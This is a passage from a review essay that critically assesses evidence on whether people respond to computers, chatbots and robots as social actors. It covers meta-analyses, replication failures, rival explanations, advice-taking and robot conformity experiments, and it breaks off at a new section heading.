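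However, there are only nine studies on prosocial behaviour and eight on moral engagement. Zhou and colleagues checked for publication bias only where they had at least ten studies, so they did not check either result. Unpublished null results could have inflated both averages, although it would take many to remove a difference as large and consistent as the one in prosocial behaviour.

Choices in strategic games differed much less. The partner in these games can respond, so a player may lose by treating it badly, whereas a dictator loses nothing by giving little. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people give machines the same "instrumental value" as humans but less "intrinsic value". That is, people treat a machine much as they would a person when they have something to gain, but do less for it when only the machine would benefit. The Prisoner's Dilemma experiment by Bazazi and colleagues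 fits this account, since participants cooperated with AI almost as often as with supposed humans but were more willing to exploit it.

Zhou and colleagues also compare their results with the Threshold Model of Social Influence, which holds that automatic reactions are the same towards humans and machines, while deliberate social responses are stronger towards humans. They see partial support for it. But following advice and taking a risk on a partner are usually deliberate, and those responses showed no clear difference between humans and machines. Whether a response benefits the participant or the partner seems to explain the pattern better than whether it is automatic.

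### Gifts that a machine could use

People may give less to a machine simply because a program has no use for money. *One size fits all?* examined this problem with a task that measures social mindfulness, or consideration for other people's choices in small matters. Participants choose one of three objects, such as two blue pens and a black one, knowing a partner will choose next. Taking a blue pen is considerate because it leaves the partner a choice of colours.

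In the first experiment, 32 people took home Cozmo, a small robot that can recognise faces and play games, and spent at least 20 minutes a day with it for three days. On both the first and third days, their choices were no more considerate when Cozmo would choose next than when nobody would, even though they saw the robot as more human-like by the third day.

The researchers then asked 180 students how useful objects would be to humans and to robots. The objects in the original task scored 5.8 out of 10 for humans and 1.3 for robots. Someone who ignored a robot's wishes about pens may simply have assumed that it had no such wishes. A new set, including routers and USB sticks, scored about 4.7 for both.

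With these objects, 200 other students did appear considerate towards robots. They took the considerate option about 7% more often than their colour preferences predicted, whether or not the description of the robot mentioned feelings. For human partners, the figure was 3% with a neutral description and 11% with one that mentioned feelings. The statistical test showed no clear difference between robots and humans.

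The second experiment had no condition in which participants chose without anyone choosing after them. It measured colour preferences with four objects, two of each colour, so a person clicking at random would pick a particular colour half the time. With three objects, the same person would pick one of the matching pair two-thirds of the time, and would seem considerate for leaving the next person both colours. Careless answers could therefore have produced some of the increase for both partners, and made participants' treatment of robots and humans look more similar than it was.

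The experiments still show a weakness in older comparisons. Part of the −0.65 may reflect what researchers asked people to give. That figure is therefore better evidence of whether people will share money with a machine than of whether they will consider a machine's needs when it plausibly has some.

### What "no clear difference" means

The pooled estimate for how natural an interaction felt is −0.37, almost the same as for moral engagement, but only the moral engagement estimate is significant. The results of the five naturalness studies vary so much that the true average could be anywhere from −1.24 to 0.50. The lack of a significant difference therefore reflects imprecise data and does not show that people find conversations with machines as natural as conversations with humans.

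The evidence on behavioural trust is much better. The interval excludes an average difference of more than about 0.16 in either direction. Zhou and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. It was 0.077, so the data are about 13 times (1/0.077) more likely if there is no difference than if there is one.

That figure depends on what "a difference" means. Zhou and colleagues used a standard assumption that gives half its weight to differences larger than about 0.7 in either direction. Results close to zero are strong evidence against differences that large, but hardly any evidence against a difference of 0.1. An alternative assumption gave a similar answer, but it also allowed for large effects, so the agreement doesn't settle whether there is a small difference. For trust measured by ratings, even the Bayes factor is ambiguous, because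 the data are less than three times as likely if there is no difference as they are if there is one. People may well say that they trust machines slightly less than they trust other people.

Heterogeneity is a separate problem, because an average near zero can conceal large effects in opposite directions. The pooled difference in satisfaction is 0.09, but the preprint of the same review, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), separates the results by situation. People were more satisfied with a machine than with a human when the two sides had opposing goals (0.49), but there was no clear difference when they cooperated (−0.08). Perhaps losing to a program is less unpleasant than losing to a person.

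Behavioural trust varies too. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests the true effects have a standard deviation of at least 0.2. If so, people could trust a machine 0.4 less than a person in one setting and 0.4 more in another, although the average is close to zero. Someone planning to use a medical chatbot would need evidence from similar settings.

Similarly, people may admit more to a machine but write longer answers to a person, and the average for self-disclosure would not show these opposite effects.

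Even when participants respond equally to machines and people, their responses may not be social, because they have equally good reasons to rely on partners that perform equally well. The same doubt applies to pooled comparisons of how persuasive AI and people are.

### One average or many

An earlier meta-analysis by Fox and colleagues (2015), which Zhou and colleagues discuss, compared virtual characters controlled by people with those controlled by programs. The two can look identical on a screen, so this comparison comes close to isolating the effect of believing that a person is present. Characters controlled by people had more social influence, which is also evidence against the strong claim.

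Fox and colleagues combined opinions, feelings, task performance and bodily reactions into one measure of influence. Zhou and colleagues object that this hides differences between the responses, and their own results support the objection. Averaging their figures for prosocial behaviour (−0.65) and behavioural trust (−0.02) would suggest that people respond somewhat less to machines in general, but that average would predict neither response well.

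### Imagined and live encounters

Some studies in the review asked people to imagine dealing with a machine or a person, while others had them do it. Zhou and colleagues report that, on a group of ratings covering rapport, empathy, responsiveness and concern for the customer, machines scored much lower than humans in imagined encounters (−0.71, from five studies) but not in live ones (0.08, from twelve). Participants who read about a machine apparently expected it to be colder than it seemed to those who dealt with one.

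This result is easy to overstate because the studies also measured different things. Taken separately, only concern for the customer showed a clear disadvantage for machines (−0.87, from three studies). Empathy (−0.22) and rapport (0.17) did not, and the estimate for rapport is so imprecise that the true effect could be large in either direction. If the imagined encounters were mostly those that asked about customer service, what participants rated may explain part of the gap. The live studies still show no sign of a general disadvantage for machines in these ratings.

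The difference in responsibility is also larger in imagined encounters (−0.63) than in live ones (−0.19). Nine of the twelve studies used imagined encounters, so the overall figure of −0.51 mostly reflects how people assign responsibility in hypothetical situations. Three live studies are too few to show that people hold machines and humans equally responsible in practice. The live studies all took place in laboratories and those with imagined encounters took place online, so the effect of the encounter type cannot be separated from that of the setting.

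The gap also depended on how the partners appeared. Machines seemed much less capable of intentional action than humans when participants met them face to face (−1.25), but the difference was smaller through a computer (−0.37). Physical robots also fared worse on competence (−0.67) than virtual agents (−0.23). These results can be consistent with the evidence that social cues strengthen responses. Robots usually have more cues than a text window, but so does a human met face to face, and participants can see exactly what the robot lacks.

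The same point applies to the finding on appearance. People liked the machine less than the human when the two looked different (−0.54), but the difference nearly vanished when they looked alike (−0.06). Zhou and colleagues infer that designers can improve impressions of a machine by adjusting its appearance. However, a study can make the two look alike either by giving the machine a face or by hiding the person behind a text window, which removes the person's advantage of being seen without improving the machine.

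Some of these patterns may be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues considered 25 characteristics of the studies, for up to 12 kinds of response, and tested each one separately wherever they had enough data. To guard against false positives, they required both a significant result and a Bayes factor above 3. The difference between imagined and live encounters is far above that threshold, with a Bayes factor of nearly 300, but the finding on looks and liking, at about 4.6, is less secure. No characteristic of the participants, such as age, gender or country, made a robust difference.

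### Customers

Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, pooled 943 effects from 327 experiments with robots, chatbots and algorithms, published up to June 2023. They did not require the machine to perform as well as the employee it was compared with. Their results are therefore more relevant than Zhou's to companies that want to know whether customers will accept a machine in place of an employee, but less suitable for testing the strong claim.

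Overall, customers responded slightly less favourably to machines than to people, with an average correlation of −0.127 (a d of about −0.26). The gap was widest for ratings of human-likeness (−0.82) and warmth (−0.47), and smaller for opinions of the company (−0.15). For behaviour, such as choosing the agent or buying something, the averages were between −0.03 and −0.08, and none was statistically significant.

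Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that customers may be sceptical of machines but behave as they would with a human employee. This is probably too confident, because only 92 of the 943 effects concerned behaviour, and the intervals for choosing the agent and for buying both extend to a d of around −0.24, almost as low as the average for all responses. Around 70% of the experiments also used imagined scenarios. However, the results suggest that a company that relied on ratings of warmth would overestimate the damage to sales.

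The analysis predicts that people in embarrassing situations, such as buying an antifungal treatment, respond more favourably to a chatbot than to a human, by about 0.6. This is probably for the same reason that people admit more drug use to a computer. All three kinds of machine were also at less of a disadvantage when they delivered bad news, such as a refused loan. The strong claim can therefore be wrong in either direction, since people sometimes prefer a machine because they do not see it as a person.

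The disadvantage of chatbots and algorithms compared with people was smaller in more recent studies, though robots' disadvantage was not. This does not fit well with Heyselaar's novelty explanation, which would predict a growing gap. But newer chatbots work better, which would improve customers' responses whether or not those responses were social. Zhou and colleagues held performance equal and found no robust effect of publication year.

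Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, updated the data and examined what was at stake for the customer. Machines were rated lower than people for human-likeness, warmth and competence. Their ratings largely improved when a task could hurt the customer's self-esteem, as private tutoring can, but largely worsened when bystanders were watching. The analysis also suggests that people can see a machine as warm and competent without first seeing it as human-like, but it relies on correlations between ratings, so it can't establish which perception comes first. If Miederer and colleagues are right, a high warmth rating is weak evidence that someone is treating a machine as a person.

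### Language with current chatbots

Zhou's searches ended in February 2024, and no study of generative AI met the criteria. Most of the machines followed fixed rules, used older forms of machine learning or had a hidden human operator, and most participants met them only once. The researchers did not register their plans beforehand, and they chose their categories after seeing what the studies had measured, though before pooling any results. "Social alignment", for example, combines taking advice, matching a partner's movements and deciding how close to stand. Another team might have separated these and found a difference in one of them.

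Conversation partners often adopt each other's words and grammar, so language can be used to check whether people still align with current systems. Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, analysed 1,319 conversations between users and GPT-4o. They counted small grammatical words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions, which reflect a person's style more than the topic. They then measured how closely each user message resembled the chatbot's previous message, and how closely it resembled a random chatbot message from another conversation.

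On a scale from 0 to 1, users' messages were 0.037 more similar to those of their own chatbot than to those from other conversations. The chatbot's messages were 0.068 more similar to those of its own user, so the chatbot adapted more than the users did. Some of the users' apparent alignment may result from the chatbot's adaptation, because a user who never changes style will still resemble a chatbot that has copied it.

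A better sign that users adapt is that their similarity to the chatbot rose by about 0.004 with each turn, while the chatbot's similarity to them stayed level after its first reply. The rise came from the words for "I" and "you", which users shifted towards the chatbot's pattern over nine turns (d = 0.14 and 0.22, respectively). It was strongest in a mixed group of conversations that included casual chat, role-play and brainstorming, and absent when people wanted help with code. The trend is small, and similarity rose in only half of the conversations.

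Part of the convergence may have nothing to do with the chatbot. Users said "I" less often as a conversation went on, which brought their language closer to that of GPT-4o, since it rarely uses "I". But Chen and colleagues found the same decline in 500 telephone calls between strangers, and suggest that people generally talk about themselves less once a conversation is under way. The change in "you" is harder to explain this way.

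The telephone calls also provide a human comparison. Callers' use of grammatical words became less similar over time, so people seem to converge with a chatbot but diverge from each other. However, the calls were spoken and the chats were written, and the average turn was about 18 words in the calls and over 300 in the chats. Chen and colleagues accept that they can't attribute the difference to whether the partner was a chatbot or a person. A fair test would have people exchange written messages of similar length with either a chatbot or a person.

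Earlier research also casts doubt on whether such alignment is social. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which people copied a computer's grammar more than a human's, apparently because they thought the computer was less capable. People may simplify their speech for a foreign visitor for the same reason. If that explains the effect, the effect should weaken with a fluent chatbot, and equal alignment with machines and humans would be partly a coincidence. Students do seem to overestimate how well a chatbot understands them. In an experiment reported in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (Petrasch and Jucks, 2026), students expected ChatGPT to catch sarcasm in 36% of cases where only background knowledge revealed it. People also make this mistake about each other, but the experiment had no human partner for comparison.

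Chen and colleagues also describe a more direct comparison from customer service, in which users' first messages to a chatbot built on a language model were 14.5% less polite than those to a human, and slightly less grammatical. Users may just have been saving effort, since a chatbot will answer a curt question as helpfully as a polite one. But if they had responded to the chatbot as they do to a person, they would have been equally polite to both.

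## Weak study designs and rival explanations

Experiments on social responses to machines tend to share the same weaknesses, so a long list of positive results is less convincing than it looks. Even a real effect can have several causes, which lead to different predictions about how people will treat machines after using them for years.

### Small samples and untested questionnaires

In *Crisis Ahead?*, Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022) looked for warning signs in nine recent meta-analyses of experiments with robots. Four reported the median number of participants per study, and these medians ranged from 21 to 37. In another, on robots that assist with cognitive training, about three-quarters of the studies had fewer than 20 participants.

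A study that divides 21 to 37 people into two groups has only about a 20% to 30% chance of detecting a medium effect. The chance rises to roughly 60% to 85% if everyone meets both versions of a robot and each person's two scores are moderately correlated. Most of the meta-analyses that estimated effects found small to moderate ones, so even these figures are too high for many studies.

Low power also makes a significant result less credible. Suppose researchers test 100 ideas, of which 20 are true, and each study has a 25% chance of detecting a true effect. About five of the true ideas would produce significant results, and so would about four of the 80 false ones, because a false idea has a 5% chance of passing the usual test. Nearly half of the significant results would be wrong. If each study had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, about 16 true ideas would produce significant results,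 and about a fifth of all significant results would be wrong.

The early Stanford experiments had similar problems. Their main comparisons had between 10 and 28 people on each side. If ten experiments each had a 50% chance of success, all ten would succeed about once in a thousand tries. An unbroken run of successes from such small studies would therefore require either unusually large effects or unpublished failures. Nass and colleagues did publish some null results, such as the one for team labels, but it isn't clear how many others they found.

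Questionnaires are another weakness. In *The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ)* (2025), Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues describe their earlier survey of papers from a conference on virtual characters, which found 89 questionnaires in 81 studies. Of these questionnaires, 76% appeared in only one paper. When teams write their own questions, their results may differ because they asked different things. Using many measures also raises the risk of false positives. With five independent tests at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%.

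Fitrianie's team worked with more than a hundred researchers to develop a standard questionnaire with 90 items, or 24 in its short version, which should make studies easier to compare. They argue that a replication can use a different robot or chatbot if it gives people the same experience, because they assume the experience causes the effect. But it is doubtful that people's reported experience drives what they do, since more skilled health chatbots improved people's opinions with little effect on use.

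Leichtmann's team also found that many papers left out effect sizes, confidence intervals or even averages, so some meta-analysts had to discard studies. The team's assessment, which it calls preliminary, shows that robot research has many of the faults that have led to failed replications in other fields, but it does not show which findings are false.

### Attempts to repeat the findings

Few researchers have repeated robot experiments. Leichtmann and colleagues describe a team that doubted its own study of trust in robots because the study had only 42 participants. The team repeated it with 200 people and the same robot, with 140 people and a different robot, and online with 396 people. None of the three experiments reproduced most of the original results, and the team concluded that its main finding had been a false positive. These failures are particularly informative because the team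 knew the original procedure and had no obvious reason to want the replications to fail.

Teams in Germany, the United States and Mexico tested 47, 51 and 72 people on the joint Simon effect, a change in how fast people respond when they share a simple reaction task with a partner. The effect persisted when the partner was a robot. Reaction times are harder to adjust deliberately than ratings, so this is useful evidence for one kind of social response, but it is a poor guide to whether someone would take the robot's advice. The teams also wanted to test how people perceived the robot, but two of them lost the data.

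A much larger project gives some idea of how well published findings replicate in general. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The replications confirmed 55% of the claims, or 49% if each paper counts once. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications, equivalent to a d of about 0.5 and 0.2. Half of the replications had at least a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, so small replication samples explain few of the failures.

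The 55% is a reasonable starting point for a published claim when nothing else is known about it, but it is not an estimate for CASA, whose best-known experiments are older. For an experiment with ten people per group, the starting point should probably be lower. The rate for papers also depends on how success is judged, ranging from 29% to 75% across thirteen methods.

A failed replication doesn't always mean that the original finding was false. Tyner and colleagues point out that a replication can miss a real effect, have a poor design or differ from the original in a way that seemed unimportant. *How can we make sound replication decisions* (Davis-Stober, 2025) describes Fanelli's argument that even a healthy field should expect some failed replications, partly because populations change. That argument could defend a weak version of CASA, but not the claim by Reeves and Nass that the media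 equation "applies to everyone" and that "thinking will not make it go away".

CASA also depends on research about people. *Social Psychology and Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) notes that many robot studies build on accepted results from psychology and so require trust in those results. CASA depends on such results especially heavily because each experiment starts from one. If that finding about people is false, a positive result with a computer can't show that people treat the computer as they would a person.

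Direct replications of CASA experiments are rare. After repeating the politeness experiment, Heyselaar called for direct replications of the other CASA studies. She suggested that nobody had tried one sooner because the theory implied that the results would be the same thirty years later.

FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?* is a searchable atlas that links more than 4,400 findings to attempts to repeat them. It lists no replication of Leichtmann and Nitsch's *Is the Social Desirability Effect in Human–Robot Interaction overestimated?* (2020), which found no politeness towards robots. According to the entry, a missing record means only that the atlas has not indexed an attempt, and is not evidence of a failed replication. The same caution applies to any CASA experiment without a recorded replication.

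### What different explanations predict

When people do respond socially to a machine, at least five explanations are possible. They may be following an automatic habit, as Nass and Moon argued, or reacting to something new, as Heyselaar suggests. They may have learned separate scripts for machines, or they may be responding to the people who made the machine. They may also be following hints in the experiment about the expected answer, which psychologists call demand characteristics.

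| Explanation | As users gain experience | As machines become more human-like |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic habit | No change | Response stays or grows stronger |
| Novelty | Response fades | Response returns with each new kind of machine, then fades |
| Learned scripts | Users develop regular ways of treating machines | Depends on what users have learned from similar machines |
| People behind the machine | Depends on what users believe about its makers | Response weakens if the machine seems to act on its own |
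| Demand characteristics | No change | Response grows in experiments whose purpose becomes more obvious, but not elsewhere |

Reeves and Nass explicitly predicted that experience would make no difference, and Heyselaar explicitly predicted that social responses would fade. Most of the other entries are inferences from the explanations. More than one explanation may be true, since a user could thank a chatbot out of habit while being annoyed with the company that built it.

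### Habit

If social responses come from habit, people who think more carefully should show them less. *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century* (Lombard and Xu, 2021) describes research by Lee on computers that flatter their users. People who thought analytically responded less to the flattery than people who relied on intuition. Cartoon characters made the computer seem more trustworthy and socially attractive, but did not make its flattery more effective. Both results fit habit better than a sincere belief that the computer is like a person.

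The difference in thinking style also limits the claim, because it means the response is stronger in some people than in others. Lee could not assign people a thinking style at random, and analytical people may discount flattery from anyone, in which case the result would not be specific to machines. A better test would have a random half of participants remember a long number while they talked to the computer. If habit is the cause, that half should respond more socially, because they have less attention to spare.

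Other observations suggest that people notice something odd about social machines. Lombard and Xu cite a study in which some participants laughed when a robot greeted them, which people rarely do when another person says hello. They also cite one in which people showed a different personality to chatbots than to other people. One would not expect either result if people simply treated the machine as another person without thinking.

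### Novelty

Novelty could still have influenced the participants in the 1990s, even though they used computers every day. Heyselaar argues that they mostly used them for email and word processing, so a computer that taught them and commented on their answers was new to them. This distinction is fair, and it means that researchers should measure how often someone has dealt with a machine that behaves socially, rather than how long they have owned a computer.

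Heyselaar cites studies of repeated use in support. Children at first learned more from robot tutors than from traditional teaching, but the advantage shrank after three weeks. In another study, people who talked to a chatbot over three weeks found it less likeable, believable and intimate with each conversation. Lombard and Xu describe a similar pattern with physical distance. In single trials, people let a short robot come closer than a tall one, but the difference faded over three weeks of repeated trials.

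These studies can't separate the effect of novelty wearing off from the effect of users learning what the machines could do. Users will enjoy a repetitive chatbot less by the third week even if its novelty never mattered. Enthusiasm for a new human acquaintance can also fade, so without a human comparison, a decline in enthusiasm for a machine doesn't show that people have stopped treating it socially.

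Novelty does not explain other evidence well. In one flattery experiment, the experienced computer users were the ones who responded, and meta-analyses have found no reliable effect of publication year on trust or social presence. *How human are our machines?* (2025), a doctoral thesis from the University of Amsterdam, reports further problems for CASA with robots. People who saw a robot as a teammate felt and behaved no more like a team than people who didn't. People whom a robot had helped did not return the favour, even when it had a face. Robots are still unusual enough that novelty should have encouraged a social response in both experiments. Data from children who used a robot at home for eight weeks showed no robust long-term link between social presence and companionship.

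Novelty can explain any outcome if researchers decide what counts as novel only after seeing the results. Heyselaar counts a lost robot that asked for help in 2016 as novel and robots in 2021 as no longer novel, apparently because the first study found a social response and the second did not. A defender could answer that people now know enough about other devices for robots to seem familiar, but researchers would still need a way to decide in advance what is new. Petrasch and Jucks expect CASA to apply to chatbots because these are "still emerging", yet about two-thirds of the 327 students in their experiment reported extensive or very extensive experience with them.

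### Scripts for machines

Gambino and colleagues think people have learned how machines behave and follow separate scripts for them. Some evidence that people use more than one script comes from a receptionist robot in a university building. Lee, Kiesler and Forlizzi (2010) analysed what visitors typed to it and found that half greeted it first. Those who did were more sociable and polite afterwards and paid more attention to its stories. The researchers concluded that some visitors treated the robot as a receptionist and others as an information kiosk.

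Visitors weren't assigned to greet the robot, so those who did may simply have been more sociable already. Researchers could test this by having the robot say hello first to a random half of visitors. If that half then behaved more sociably than the rest, the greeting would seem to trigger a script. But that result would not show that people had learned the script from earlier machines, which is the distinctive part of Gambino's theory.

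In a study that Gambino's team describes, people received the same messages from either a robot or a human. Their written comments suggested that the robot made them feel connected, while the human seemed impersonal. This difference is hard to explain if people apply the same social script to both. Participants may have expected less warmth from the robot and been pleasantly surprised, but a few sentences from each person are better for suggesting that explanation than for testing it.

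The theory's main difficulty is that it predicts change but not its direction. Gambino and colleagues treat both growing trust in a smartphone agent and children's fading responses to robots as signs of learning. They admit that researchers still have to discover which scripts exist. They also make the bolder suggestion that habits formed with machines may carry over to people. For example, someone used to giving a chatbot curt orders might become more curt with coworkers, which researchers could check over time.

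### The people behind the machine

People can behave socially around an object without directing that behaviour at it. Dourish's review of Reeves and Nass describes a reader who crumples up a newspaper because an article annoys them, without treating the newspaper as a social actor. *Social Computing* argues that it is reasonable to react socially to an installation program if the program represents a person or group. On that view, someone can reasonably resent a pushy program because a company decided to make it pushy.

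In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) tested whether people respond to the computer itself or to a person they imagine behind it. In the first of two experiments, everyone had the same interaction with a computer, but the researchers told one group that they were dealing with a computer and the other that they were dealing with its programmers. The groups responded differently. The second experiment replaced the programmer with a "networker", an imagined person in another room, and the groups again differed. Sundar and Nass reasoned that if people normally had the programmer or another person in mind, telling them they were dealing with that person would have changed nothing. They concluded that people respond to the computer itself.

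This counts against the idea that people ordinarily think of a computer exactly as they would its programmer. It doesn't rule out a weaker version, in which users have a vague sense that somebody made the machine. An experimenter who mentions the programmers makes people think about them more than usual, and that alone could change people's answers.

The experiments also count against the strong claim that people respond to computers as they do to people. Participants who had the same interaction responded differently depending on whether they believed they were dealing with a computer or a person. If the strong claim were true, that belief should have made no difference. Sundar and Nass's results are therefore evidence that people respond socially to the computer itself, but also that they respond to it differently than they would to a person.

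It is unclear whether people think of the computer as a single social actor. Lombard and Xu describe an experiment by Nass and Steuer (1993) that varied both the voices people heard and the computers that produced them. The voice had a larger effect than the machine on how accurate and fair an evaluation seemed. People may therefore treat a voice that moves to another computer as the same speaker, and they probably think of a chatbot as the same on a phone and a laptop. Moving participants to an identical computer, as in the politeness experiments, might not separate them from a chatbot.

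Researchers could test whether the company matters by varying who asks for the ratings (the chatbot's maker or an independent organisation) and, separately, where people give them (in the chatbot or on another website). If users give kinder ratings whenever the maker asks, they are probably responding to the company. If they give kinder ratings only inside the chatbot, they are more likely responding to the machine.

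### Hints in the experiment

The first politeness experiment used a plain design in which the computer did not present itself as a person, but participants can also take hints from the procedure. If an experimenter sends them to another room to rate a computer, they may assume the experimenter wants an independent opinion. They might then be more critical to help the experimenter, without considering the computer's feelings.

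Defenders of CASA can reply that each participant in the politeness experiment saw only one version of the procedure. Participants could not know that others were rating the computer from a different place, so the hypothesis was hard to guess. This is a good defence of that experiment, but not of studies like the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment on gendered AI, where participants met partners with several different labels.

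Researchers can check whether a procedure hints at the expected result by describing it to people who haven't taken part and asking how they would respond. If these people predict the reported difference, the procedure alone may be enough to produce it. A correct prediction would not prove that demand characteristics caused the result, since people may also know how they would really behave.

Researchers can also watch people when no experimenter is asking for their opinion. Some visitors greeted the receptionist robot, which suggests that some social behaviour towards machines happens in ordinary life. But Tourangeau (2001) pointed out that much of the support for social responses to computers came from laboratories, and the web survey of about 3,000 people found little sign of them. Respondents saw only one version of the survey and had no experimenter beside them. The contrast is consistent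 with laboratories exaggerating the effect, although the survey also measured a different response, people's admissions of sensitive behaviour.

### A revised theory

Lombard and Xu proposed a revision of CASA called Media Are Social Actors, partly because CASA had never listed the propositions that researchers should test. Their version lists nine. They argue that every media technology has some potential to produce a social response, and that people can respond either mindlessly or by consciously attributing human qualities to a machine. Someone who names their car, for example, probably does so deliberately, because a car offers few social cues.

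The revision also tries to specify which cues are enough to make a machine seem like a social actor. "Primary" cues include a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice and a human or animal shape, and any one of them should be enough. "Secondary" cues, such as language, size and a machine-like voice, are not enough on their own. Lombard and Xu predict that the quality of cues matters more than their number.

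These predictions are an improvement because they are specific enough to be proved wrong. For example, a robot with only a face should seem more social than one with several secondary cues. Xu's later meta-analysis doesn't clearly support such a ranking, since language had a larger average effect than appearance on both social presence and trust. But with only four or five comparisons for presence, the averages are too uncertain to refute the ranking.

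Other parts of the revision are harder to test. Lombard and Xu say that interactivity should also be enough to produce a social response, so the theory can cover text chatbots that have only secondary cues. They count the eerie feeling a nearly human robot can cause as a sign of strong social presence, so attraction and revulsion both support the theory. They even find a social element in using a hammer, because the user works out its purpose and depends on it. With a definition this broad, it is hard to say what would count as a non-social response.

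### Null results

Lombard and Xu argue that CASA can hold even if people treat machines differently from people, because people also respond differently to children, strangers and friends, and all of those responses are social. This is true, but accepting it means giving up the stronger claim that people treat machines as they treat people. Knowing that someone's response to a chatbot is social in this broad sense doesn't help to predict whether they will be polite to it.

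CASA's defenders could already attribute a null result to too few cues, careful thinking or scripts for machines, and the novelty explanation lets them also attribute it to the technology no longer being new. Each of these explanations could be right in a particular case. But Leichtmann and colleagues warn that when a theory doesn't specify its limits, researchers can always find another difference to explain a failed replication, which makes the hypothesis impossible to refute in practice.

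Null results may have little effect on how recent papers treat the theory. Petrasch and Jucks cite the failed politeness replication but still assume that CASA applies to chatbots, partly because chatbots give more advanced social cues than desktop computers. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes the original effects as demonstrated and attributes the theory's limits to the simpler machines of the time. It includes favouritism towards computer teammates among those effects, although the 1996 experiment detected an effect only from the shared evaluation, not from the team label.

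The theory can still fail a test if its supporters say beforehand what they expect. Supporters of the original version did, so the failed politeness replication counts against it. Testing the later explanations will also require predictions made in advance. Researchers could compare a chatbot tutor with a human tutor who sends the same messages. They would first measure how much each participant has used chatbots and confirm in a pilot study that the chatbot has enough social cues. If habit explains politeness, new and experienced users should be equally polite to the chatbot, but if novelty explains it, experienced users should be less polite. Supporters of the script explanation would need to state in advance how experienced users will treat the chatbot differently from the human.

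Robot researchers have begun planning a project called "Many Robots", which would run experiments of this kind at several laboratories at once. The organisers say in *Best Practices for Enabling Reproducible & Replicable Studies in Human-Robot Interaction* that they still need to choose which theoretically important findings to repeat and which robots to use.

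## Following a machine's advice or instructions

Someone who takes a chatbot's advice may be giving in to it as they would to a confident friend. Or they may expect the advice to be right, or want to avoid working out the answer themselves. All of these reasons lead to the same choice, so the rate at which people follow machines doesn't show whether they treat machines as social actors. But someone who follows a chatbot for its accuracy should stop once it makes enough visible mistakes, while someone who finds it awkward to disagree might carry on.

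### How to separate the reasons

One kind of experiment that can help is to vary the social cues and keep accuracy the same, for example by giving identical recommendations through a warm chatbot with a name and through a plain text box. If people follow the chatbot more, a difference in accuracy can't be the reason. They may still expect a warm adviser to be more accurate, so researchers should also ask how accurate they expect each one to be.

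In the other kind of study, researchers vary the machine's accuracy and keep the cues the same. If people follow the accurate version far more, they are mostly responding to its accuracy. If a version still influences people after they have seen it fail repeatedly, that influence probably comes from something else, such as its arguments or social pressure.

When answers are numbers, researchers often measure influence by the weight of advice:

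weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose someone guesses 40, receives the advice 60 and settles on 50. They have moved 10 of the 20 units towards the advice, so its weight is 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. When the advice is close to the first answer, a small change can produce an extreme weight. Someone who moves from 40 to 43 after hearing 41 scores 3. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore left out advice within five units of the first forecast and limited the weights to between 0 and 1. Its 69 participants gave an average weight of 0.41 to a personal AI and 0.44 to a human expert. A second method, which fitted one weight to many rounds, gave 0.55 for the personal AI, so weights from studies that calculate them differently aren't comparable.

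Giving a machine's advice a high weight can be reasonable. If a person's errors typically have size s, the adviser's have size a, and the errors are independent and unbiased, the most accurate final answer gives the advice a weight of s²/(s² + a²). This weight is 0.5 if the two are equally accurate and 0.8 if the person's errors are twice as large as the adviser's. Someone who moves halfway towards a good AI's advice may therefore be trusting it too little, and doesn't need a social motive to move that far.

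### Groups of robots

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. People gave the wrong answer about a third of the time, although they almost never did so when they answered alone. The task is a good test of social pressure because participants can see that the group is wrong.

Vollmer, Read and colleagues (*Children conform, adults resist*, 2018) repeated the task with three small humanoid robots. Of 60 adults, 20 did it alone, 20 with three human actors and 20 with the robots. The actors and robots gave wrong answers on 12 of the 18 trials. On those trials, adults with human actors made significantly more errors than adults on their own, and 83% of their errors matched the actors' answer. Adults with robots were no less accurate than adults on their own.

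This is strong evidence against the strong claim, because the task did produce conformity to people. It doesn't rule out a small effect of robots, since the experiment had only a 78% chance of detecting a medium to large one. But two earlier teams also found no conformity to robots in Asch's task.

Vollmer's team then tested 43 children aged seven to nine, 21 alone and 22 with the robots. The children were less accurate when the robots were wrong, and 74% of their errors on those trials matched the robots' answer. Their accuracy did not fall on the other trials, so distraction can't easily explain the result. The experiment had no child actors, so it can't show whether children conform to robots as much as to other children. The team also accepts that the children may have been deferring to the adult who had brought the robots.

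Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018), in *Humans Conform to Robots*, used a task with no obvious answer. Thirty people played a game with three toy-like robots in which they matched a word, such as "irony", to one of six drawings. Before giving their final answer, half of them saw which cards the robots had picked. In six of the 20 rounds, all three robots picked a different card from the participant's. People who could see this switched to the robots' card 29% of the time, compared with 6% for people who couldn't.

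Most of the details suggest that participants switched because they thought the robots might be right. In one round everyone had chosen the same card at first, presumably because it fitted the word well, and nobody switched. After switching and learning that the robots were right, participants switched again in the next such round 55% of the time, compared with 29% if the robots had been wrong. These percentages are based on only about 26 switches. When asked why they switched, 69% mentioned the robots' intelligence or their greater number, and nobody mentioned peer pressure.

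Salomons and colleagues report that people who saw the robots' choices rated the pressure they felt higher, at 2.7 against 1.6 out of 5, but their paper also describes 1 as "agree" and 5 as "disagree", which would reverse the result. *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, a follow-up with 63 people by Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, concluded that people conform to robots both because they believe the group and because they feel pressure from it.

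### A robot in charge

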